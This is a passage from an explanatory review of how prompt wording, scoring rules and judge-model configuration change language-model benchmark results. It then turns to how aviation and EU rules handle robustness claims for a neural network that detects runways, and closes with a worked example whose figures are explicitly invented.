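| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The researchers' conclusion that frontier models are about as sensitive as smaller ones holds for typos. But padding, the change most like those in the 2024 formatting study, lowered the two commercial models' scores by less than 2 points. The pure formatting effect therefore seems to have shrunk in those models while remaining large in some open ones. Both commercial models date from 2025, and GPT-5 ran with little reasoning, so current models may do better. Reasoning alone may not help much, though, since step-by-step reasoning reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss from the most harmful word-level changes only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

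The small losses from paraphrasing may also be misleading. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues suggest that it may have made the questions easier by standardising the language.

These figures are for one kind of change at a time. In a single case study, with Qwen3-8B on MMLU, the researchers applied two changes one after the other. Some pairs reduced accuracy by up to about 45%, far more than any single change, and the order of the changes affected the result.

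Romanou and colleagues also give each model a brittleness score, the share of the variance in its results that comes from the variants rather than the questions (the total Sobol' index of the variant). The score exceeds 25% for the commercial models and is around 50% for most of the open ones. A model that rarely fails can still have a high score. If a model answers 98 of 100 questions correctly under every variant, and each of the other two correctly under half of the variants, it is right 99% of the time but has a brittleness score of 51%. Romanou and colleagues ran each variant once, so the score also includes any random variation between runs.

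Studies disagree on whether larger models are less sensitive to changes in the prompt. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) finds that larger models in the same series are less sensitive, and that including one worked example in the prompt reduces sensitivity substantially. But on MMLU, Kostić and colleagues found that larger models lost more accuracy when words were replaced with synonyms (a correlation of 0.84). However, their smallest models scored close to or below the 25% expected from guessing, so they had little accuracy to lose. On the other two test sets, larger models lost less.

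### When the scoring rule causes the sensitivity

An analyst also has to decide when two answers count as the same. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, compared seven models under 12 templates (the fixed text around each question) that GPT-4o had paraphrased. A common way to score multiple-choice tests is to take the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, regardless of what it writes. With this method, Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC, a set of science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model compared the written answers with the correct ones, the standard deviation was 0.5 points.

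Rankings also became more stable. The table gives the average rank correlation between templates for the same four open models, where 1 means an identical order.

| Test set | Scored by option probability | Scored by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA | 0.15 | 0.50 |

Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity may be more an artefact of evaluation than a flaw in the models. Their results support this for ARC, but less so for GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. When people marked Gemma 2's answers to 50 GPQA questions under 12 templates, 48% of the questions were answered correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others. Because people marked the answers, a scoring rule can't explain this variation.

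### Nearly identical templates in diffusion language models

Most language models write from left to right, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and can fill them in any order, or several at once for speed. In *Understanding Evaluation Inconsistency in Diffusion Large Language Models*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) gave such a model school mathematics problems under eight templates that differed only in a few characters, such as two asterisks or the word "please" before the instruction.

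| Method | Average accuracy | Range across templates (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right model | 91.7% | 0.9 |
| Diffusion, one token per step | 77.6% | 1.1 |
| Diffusion, all tokens above 80% confidence | 76.8% | 1.4 |
| Diffusion, two tokens per step | 74.3% | 3.2 |
| Diffusion, four tokens per step | 66.0% | 3.8 |

Filling a fixed number of blanks at once makes the model clearly more sensitive. The comparison with left-to-right generation is weaker evidence because it involves a different and much more accurate model. Ranges of about one point are hard to interpret, since running the same templates on a different graphics processor changed the diffusion model's accuracy by up to 1.1 points. With the 80% rule, the template with two asterisks ranked first at the usual numerical precision and fifth at a higher one.

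In one of the problems, Carla downloads a 200 GB file at 2 GB per minute. After 40% of the download, a restart takes 20 minutes, and she has to begin the download again. The correct answer is 40 + 20 + 100 = 160 minutes. Under the plain template, the model did not account for the repeated download and answered 120. With two asterisks in front, it made the same mistake and also miscalculated the first part as 80 minutes, which brought its answer to 160. A scoring rule that checks only the final number counts this as an improvement.

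Freer rewording had a much larger effect. Across eight other templates that Zhang and colleagues describe as semantically equivalent, accuracy with one token per step ranged from 68.2% to 78.5%. The equivalence is debatable, because only seven of the eight call for a worked solution.

The researchers tested each of the eight templates with four confidence thresholds between 0.6 and 0.9. The template accounts for 74% of the variance in the 32 published accuracies, the threshold for 24% and their interaction for 2%. Someone who varied only the threshold would have measured its effect about right but missed the larger effect of the template. In another experiment, which method did better depended on the number of worked examples in the prompt. With two examples, filling one blank at a time scored 76.7% and a faster method called Elastic-Cache scored 76.1%. With four, filling one blank at a time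 scored 75.4% and Elastic-Cache scored 76.7%.

### Varying the judge

When a language model scores the answers, the choice of judge, its instructions and its temperature (how randomly it picks each word) also become factors. In *ValueFlow*, Liu, Liu and Shen (2026) scored 1,120 question-answer pairs from 0 to 10 under 24 judge configurations, which combined two judge models, three temperatures, original or reworded questions, and original or reworded answers.

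Rewording the answer changed the score by 0.55 on average, rewording the question by 0.46, and raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 by only 0.09. The only figure for changing the judge model is a rank correlation of 0.86, compared with 0.96 and 0.97 for the two kinds of rewording, which suggests that the judge model matters most. All 24 configurations gave the same score for 27% of the pairs. The largest disagreements mostly involved constructions such as negation, which is therefore difficult for judge models as well as for distance measures.

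Liu and colleagues varied the factors jointly but report each factor's effect separately and give no interactions. Their design could show, for example, whether rewording affects one judge more than the other. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) measures the interaction between judge model and prompting strategy. The interaction explains 5.6% of the variance in scores, compared with 8.7% for the judge model and 1.2% for the strategy, so most of the strategy's effect depends on which judge uses it. One judge, Gemma 27B, gave unusually low scores under the simplest strategy but not under the others.

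*AgentJudgeBench* (2026) varied the factors separately. Temperature changed a judge's average agreement with the reference by at most 0.6 points, while prompt format changed it by more than 5. The size of the format effect varied with the judge and the model under test, and on hard queries its direction could also change. These differences are also signs of an interaction, though the study was not designed to measure one.

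The paper treats the 0.6 points as an upper limit on variation between repeated runs. That may hold for averages, but individual verdicts can vary far more. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts from Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a judge picks the better of two answers. Yorke tested eight setups, which differed in which of two sets of criteria the judge used, whether it reasoned before its verdict, and whether it was given a task description. Each setup was run at least twice at temperature zero. A verdict counts as changed if it moves between a win, a tie and a loss.

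| Change to the default setup | Change in score (0–100) | Verdicts changed | Excess over reruns (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (rerun) | about 1 | 21.2% | – |
| Task description added | +0.5 | 23.3% | 3.8 |
| Accuracy comes first | −0.5 | 26.9% | 6.7 |
| Verdict without reasoning | −4.1 | 41.6% | 28.2 |
| Accuracy first, without reasoning | −4.0 | 46.6% | 35.0 |

The last column subtracts the rate at which verdicts change when the same setup is rerun, averaged over the two setups. Without the reruns, a reader might conclude that the task description changed 23.3% of the verdicts, when most of those would have changed anyway. Verdicts differed so often between the default runs partly because Yorke chose two models of nearly equal quality.

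Removing the reasoning had by far the largest effect, mainly because ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5% of verdicts. That setup also dropped several other instructions, so the effect can only be attributed to all these changes together. If the effects of the criteria and the missing reasoning were additive, changing both would lower the score by 4.6 points. It fell by 4.0, a difference well within the statistical uncertainty, so there is little sign of an interaction. Yorke changed the judge model only under the default instructions. Replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash moved the score by 0.2 points but changed 38.3% of the verdicts.

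Wording can matter more than the features an analyst deliberately varies. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 instructions for a judge that decides whether answers to 400 harmful requests are harmful. The instructions combined two procedures (checking each claim or the whole answer) with two framings (an expert persona or neutral language), each in three wordings. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as the judge, classed between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's answers as harmful, depending on the instruction. Changing only the wording shifted the result by up to 20.1 points. Copyright cases were the most sensitive, perhaps because people also disagree about which of those answers are harmful.

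Across the six models tested, neutral framing raised the harmful rate by an average of 2.8 points when the judge checked each claim and 0.3 points when it assessed the whole answer. The difference could be an interaction between framing and judging method, but with only three wordings per combination it could also be chance.

Zhang then divided the instructions among three judge models, giving the third wording of every combination to GLM-5. GLM-5 found harm in 14.2% of answers, compared with 7.9% and 8.6% for the other two judges. But when Sonnet had judged everything earlier, the rate was already 17.0% for the third wordings, compared with 9.7% for the others. The wording alone could therefore explain GLM-5's higher rate.

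Other studies more clearly identify the judge model as the main factor. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared ten reasoning models as judges on two tasks and found that the judge model was the largest source of variance. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), differences in strictness between judges account for more than 94% of the variance of a benchmark score in the default setting. Averaging over many questions removes much of the other variation but not these differences, because a strict judge is strict on every question.

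### Do model rankings survive?

Model rankings mostly stay the same across prompts when the gaps between models are larger than the effect of the prompt. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for the public sector, compared 15 models under several prompts. The typical model's score moved by 0.034 between prompts, while the best and worst models were 0.242 apart. Models in the middle could still shift by several places because their scores were close. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) tested six models with each of 58 prompts and found that the choice of model usually mattered more than the choice of prompt, although one model did much better with four of the prompts than with the rest.

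The model rankings reported by Kostić and colleagues changed fairly little after the synonym changes, although the researchers call leaderboards brittle. They use Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap. For the 253 pairs among 23 models, τ was 0.98 on MMLU, which corresponds to about 3 swapped pairs, and 0.89 on a medical test, or about 14. Romanou and colleagues report that a single kind of change altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases, but this counts even a swap between two nearly equal models as a changed ranking.

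For the safety judge, τ between instructions averaged 0.89. DeepSeek V3 ranked as the least safe model under all 12 instructions, but the order of GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet varied. For the decoding methods for diffusion models, many of which are within a point or two of each other, τ between templates averaged only 0.54. These templates also differed in the number of worked examples, so the instability isn't due to wording alone.

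A ranking of models with similar scores can change even when the prompt stays the same. In Yorke's study, GPT-4.1 mini placed 11th, 7th and 11th among 28 models in three identical runs of the judge. Zhang and colleagues recommend averaging over several templates, and report a τ of 0.94 between rankings based on all eight templates and rankings that leave one out. Each leave-one-out ranking shares seven templates with the full ranking, so this τ is weak evidence of how well the average would agree with one based on eight new templates.

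## Certifying an aircraft component: who writes down the neighbourhood

A company can release a chatbot without stating which prompts count as similar. An aircraft manufacturer has less freedom, because an aviation authority must accept its evidence before a safety-related component can fly. For example, the component might be a neural network that finds the runway in a camera image during the approach and shows the pilots how far left or right of the centreline they are, as an angle measured from the start of the runway. A similar visual landing guidance system is one of the examples in the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concept paper on machine learning.

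### Robustness without a metric

Software on airliners usually has to meet DO-178C, a 2011 standard that defines robustness as the extent to which software continues to operate correctly despite abnormal inputs and conditions. According to Delseny and colleagues, the manufacturer writes requirements for abnormal cases, reviews the design and code to check that the protections exist, and tests them with invalid values and simulated sensor failures.

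For example, a radio altimeter might measure heights from 0 to 2,500 feet. The software could be required to ignore readings outside this range and warn the pilots. Testers then enter a reading such as 9,000 and check the response. A few values are enough if the same lines of code handle every reading above 2,500 in the same way. The test needs no metric because nobody has to decide how similar 9,000 is to 2,500.

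According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in software certified under this standard. That record counts only failures to meet the requirements, so it excludes the Boeing 737 MAX accidents of 2018 and 2019, in which flight-control software reacted to a wrong sensor reading largely as specified, and the specification was at fault.

### When the training data are part of the specification

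If the runway camera produces greyscale images of 512 by 512 pixels, each input is a list of 262,144 brightness values between 0 and 1. Every list is a valid input, whether it shows a runway, a wet motorway or random noise, so a range check like the altimeter's rejects nothing. Delseny and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to sort images into classes that a tester could cover with one example each. Measuring how much of the code the tests run doesn't help either, because almost any single image runs all of it.

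The manufacturer also cannot write down which patterns of pixels show a runway, so the training images serve as that part of the specification. If none of them shows snow, engineers may be unable to tell from the written requirements whether a snow-covered runway is an abnormal condition or a normal one that the developers forgot. Delseny and colleagues therefore distinguish known perturbations, which engineers can test in the traditional way, from unknown ones, for which no requirement exists.

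The people who label the images are another source of variation. Delseny and colleagues cite a study in which researchers built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. The accuracy of existing networks fell by 3% to 15% on the first and 11% to 14% on the second. The researchers suspected that small differences in how people had labelled the images caused the drop. A similar difference could arise for the runway network if two teams of annotators marked the edge of a worn runway in slightly different places.

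### Similar images, similar settings and rounded weights

Delseny and colleagues list measuring the similarity between images among the open challenges for certification. They mention optimal transport and mutual information (a measure of how much one image reveals about another) as candidates, but no accepted solution. They also say that counting the adversarial examples found within some distance of a test set, a common way to compare models, is unacceptable for critical systems.

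Another challenge concerns the model's own settings and weights. The computer on an aircraft may store each weight with less precision than the computer that trained the network. Suppose the weights lie between −1 and 1 and the aircraft's computer stores them in steps of 1/128. Rounding to the nearest step changes a weight by at most 0.0039. In a unit that computes a weighted sum of 1,000 inputs, each equal to 1, these errors mostly cancel and typically change the sum by about 0.07. If the computer always rounds down, the errors all have the same sign and the sum falls by about 3.9. Both methods change each weight by less than 0.008, so a neighbourhood that only limits each weight's change to 0.008 includes both.

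Delseny and colleagues say that defining a suitable metric for parameters is very difficult. The manufacturer can avoid the problem for rounding, because it knows exactly which rounded weights the aircraft will carry and can test that version directly. It should run the tests on the aircraft's own computer, since the rounding of intermediate results depends on the image. Hyperparameters are harder, because retraining with a different learning rate produces a new network that needs its own evidence.

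### What EASA asks for

EASA's concept paper distinguishes two kinds of stability. A learning algorithm is stable if small changes during training, such as replacing some of the data or starting from different random weights, lead to a similar model. A trained model is stable if small changes to its input lead to similar outputs.

Stability of the learning algorithm is a limited form of global robustness over factors. Stability of the trained model is a form of global robustness over inputs, because EASA wants applicants to verify it across the whole operational design domain. It includes local robustness at each input. A separate objective covers adverse conditions, such as rare cases at the edge of the domain. EASA does not prescribe a metric, radius or tolerance for any of these, so the applicant has to propose them.

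The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the network must work as expected. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) adds that it guides the selection of training data and is central to the developer's argument. For the runway network, it might specify daylight and visibility of at least 10 kilometres. The manufacturer still has to decide which images represent these conditions, and which changes to those images the real camera could produce.

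The second issue of the concept paper, from March 2024, has no legal force and is not meant as definitive guidance. However, EASA may refer to it in a certification review item, a document that records how the agency will handle a new technical question for a particular aircraft. This could make a neighbourhood proposed by the applicant part of the agreed evidence.

Formal rules are still being developed. EASA (2026) lists a first proposal, NPA 2025-07 (10 November 2025), and a proposed third issue of the concept paper (3 June 2026). EASA places robustness testing under "AI assurance", alongside requirements, data quality and monitoring. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the comment period for the first proposal closed in March and that EASA had not published its responses as of September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual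 areas of aviation.

### The ISO/IEC and aviation standards

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Its first part, a technical report from 2021, gives an overview of statistical, formal and empirical methods. The second part, from 2023, explains how to use formal methods. ISO and IEC have begun a third part on statistical methods. EASA (2023) planned to align its definitions with the series in a research project on approving machine learning.

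The 2023 part covers local and global robustness over inputs, but not robustness over training choices. It notes that global requirements are easier to state when each input has a meaning, as in collision avoidance, than when the inputs are pixels. It leaves the choice of domain and metric to the user, so an applicant can follow the standard's method and still use a neighbourhood that is far too small for its camera.

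The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE are writing the planned aviation standard together, so it has two names, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. According to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), regulators are expected to accept it as a way to comply with their rules. The paper describes a W-shaped process, in which the first V covers the design and validation of the model and the second covers its implementation on the target hardware, which would include rounding the weights.

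According to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), SAE International and EUROCAE's presentation of the seventh draft, the first edition covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It also excludes the two highest of aviation's five assurance levels. The runway network would qualify only if the worst its failure could plausibly cause was a "major" consequence, such as a significant loss of safety margin, rather than a crash.

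The presentation calls safety in machine learning "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance", with system-level requirements guiding the performance needed. This suggests that applicants will have to derive the tolerance from their own safety analysis. The presentation doesn't mention local or global robustness, and it contains no metric.

The committee has fallen behind schedule. A first ballot produced about 1,800 comments, and in August 2025 the committee hoped to publish ED-324 in June 2026. In December 2026, EUROCAE's working-group page, *WG-114*, still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. A report of worked use cases, which could show applicants what a sufficient robustness argument looks like, has a target date of June 2027.

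### Article 15 of the AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and their providers must take measures against attacks such as manipulated training data and adversarial examples. This wording could cover local robustness and both global kinds, but the article defines none of them. It requires providers to declare "accuracy metrics", meaning performance scores, but does not prescribe how to measure the distance between inputs.

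The European Commission originally said that most of the rules for high-risk AI systems would apply from 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. The EU Council approved a postponement in June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and, for AI in regulated products, 2 August 2028.

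Neither date is a direct deadline for the runway network. The Act affects aviation mainly through Article 108, which obliges lawmakers to take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when they write aviation rules. EASA's 2025 proposal is a response to those requirements, so the manufacturer will deal with EASA's version of Article 15.

For other products, European standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. CEN and CENELEC, two standards organisations, are developing these, including one on accuracy and robustness. Once the EU has officially recognised a standard, authorities presume that a system which follows it meets the corresponding part of the law. A standard's drafters may therefore have more influence than the legislators did over what counts as a sufficient robustness test. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development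 of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, describes a request to the Commission to make this process more transparent.

### A robustness claim for the runway network

None of these documents supplies a neighbourhood, so the manufacturer has to write its own. The following numbers are invented, but they are all of kinds that a manufacturer could measure or calculate.

A safety analysis finds that the displayed angle must never be wrong by more than 0.5°, which is 26 metres sideways at a distance of 3 kilometres. The network's error on undisturbed images uses up 0.2° of this tolerance and camera-mounting errors use up 0.1°, which leaves 0.2° for the combined effect of all disturbances.

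*Camera noise.* Laboratory measurements show independent noise in each pixel, with a standard deviation of at most 1% of full brightness. Over 262,144 pixels, the L2 size of this noise is almost always between 5.09 and 5.15. An L∞ neighbourhood needs a radius of about 0.059 to contain the noise in 99.9% of images. That neighbourhood also contains changes with an L2 size of 30, including patterns designed to shift the apparent edge of the runway. An L2 neighbourhood of radius 5.15 matches the size of the noise, but it allows the whole change to point in the direction that affects the output most, whereas random noise moves the image by only about 0.01 in any given direction.

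The manufacturer measures noise by its standard deviation per pixel, sets the radius at 0.01, and accepts a small probability of failure. This choice suits camera noise but gives no protection against someone who deliberately alters the image.

*Haze.* Meteorologists define visibility by the distance at which only 5% of a beam of light remains. Contrast fades at about the same rate, so the share left at distance d, with visibility V, is

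0.05^(d/V)

When visibility is 10 kilometres, 41% of the contrast remains at 3 kilometres from the runway and 86% at 500 metres. The same weather therefore changes pixel values much more when the runway is far away. Stating the range in kilometres of visibility accounts for this, while a fixed pixel radius would not.

Flight tests show that vibration rotates the camera by up to 0.3° around its line of sight, which should not affect the displayed angle. The manufacturer also compares the original weights with the rounded ones.

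The table shows the largest change in the displayed angle at 3 kilometres. The first column of results covers each disturbance alone. The second includes the other disturbances too, and the manufacturer assumes that their effects add up in the worst case.

| Disturbance | Alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|
| Haze | 0.08° | 0.08° |
| Camera noise | 0.05° | 0.12° |
| Camera roll | 0.03° | 0.03° |
| Rounded weights | 0.01° | 0.01° |
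| Total | 0.17° | 0.24° |

Noise matters more in haze because the runway stands out less. With 41% of the contrast left, the same noise is about 2.5 times as large relative to the contrast. An engineer who tested each disturbance alone and added up the results would wrongly conclude that the network meets the 0.2° tolerance.

The manufacturer can improve the network or narrow the claim. At 2 kilometres, 55% of the contrast remains. If the effect of haze is proportional to the lost contrast, the combined total falls to 0.19°. Narrowing the claim is legitimate only if the system also hides the angle at greater distances and in poorer visibility. Otherwise the aircraft can still fail in conditions that the tests no longer cover.

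The claim then has these parts:

| Factor | Metric | Range or radius | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera noise | standard deviation per pixel | up to 1% of full brightness | laboratory tests of several cameras at different temperatures |
| Haze | visibility | 10 km or more | airport weather records, and a monitor that hides the angle in worse conditions |
| Camera roll | angle | up to 0.3° either way | vibration measured in flight |
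| Weights | none (a list of two versions) | original and rounded | tests on the aircraft's computer |

It means that, for daylight approaches at 500 to 2,000 metres from the runway, a random combination of these disturbances changes the displayed angle by more than 0.2° in at most 1 of 1,000 cases.

If 2,995 independent tests produce no failure, they support this claim with 95% confidence. For a limit of 1 in 100,000, the manufacturer would need about 300,000 tests. Successive images from one approach are not independent, so each test should use a different approach, and demonstrating the stricter limit with real flights is therefore expensive. Simulated images are cheaper, but the manufacturer must then show that they resemble real ones, which again requires a measure of similarity.

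The claim covers robustness over factors for one trained network, not global robustness over inputs or retraining with another seed. It also excludes inputs that the network should reject, such as a frozen picture or one from a dirty lens, which need separate requirements in the style of DO-178C. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a review that found no single method sufficient at every level of criticality, since formal proofs, monitoring during operation and design restrictions each cover only part of what certification requires.

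An authority could still object to the word "random". If haze close to the limit occurs in 1% of approaches, and a network fails in 5% of those and nowhere else, it fails in only 1 of 2,000 approaches overall. The network meets the claim, but its failure rate in that haze is 50 times the stated maximum. The authority could ask the manufacturer to meet the maximum failure rate separately for hazy approaches, but someone must then decide how much haze makes an approach count as hazy.
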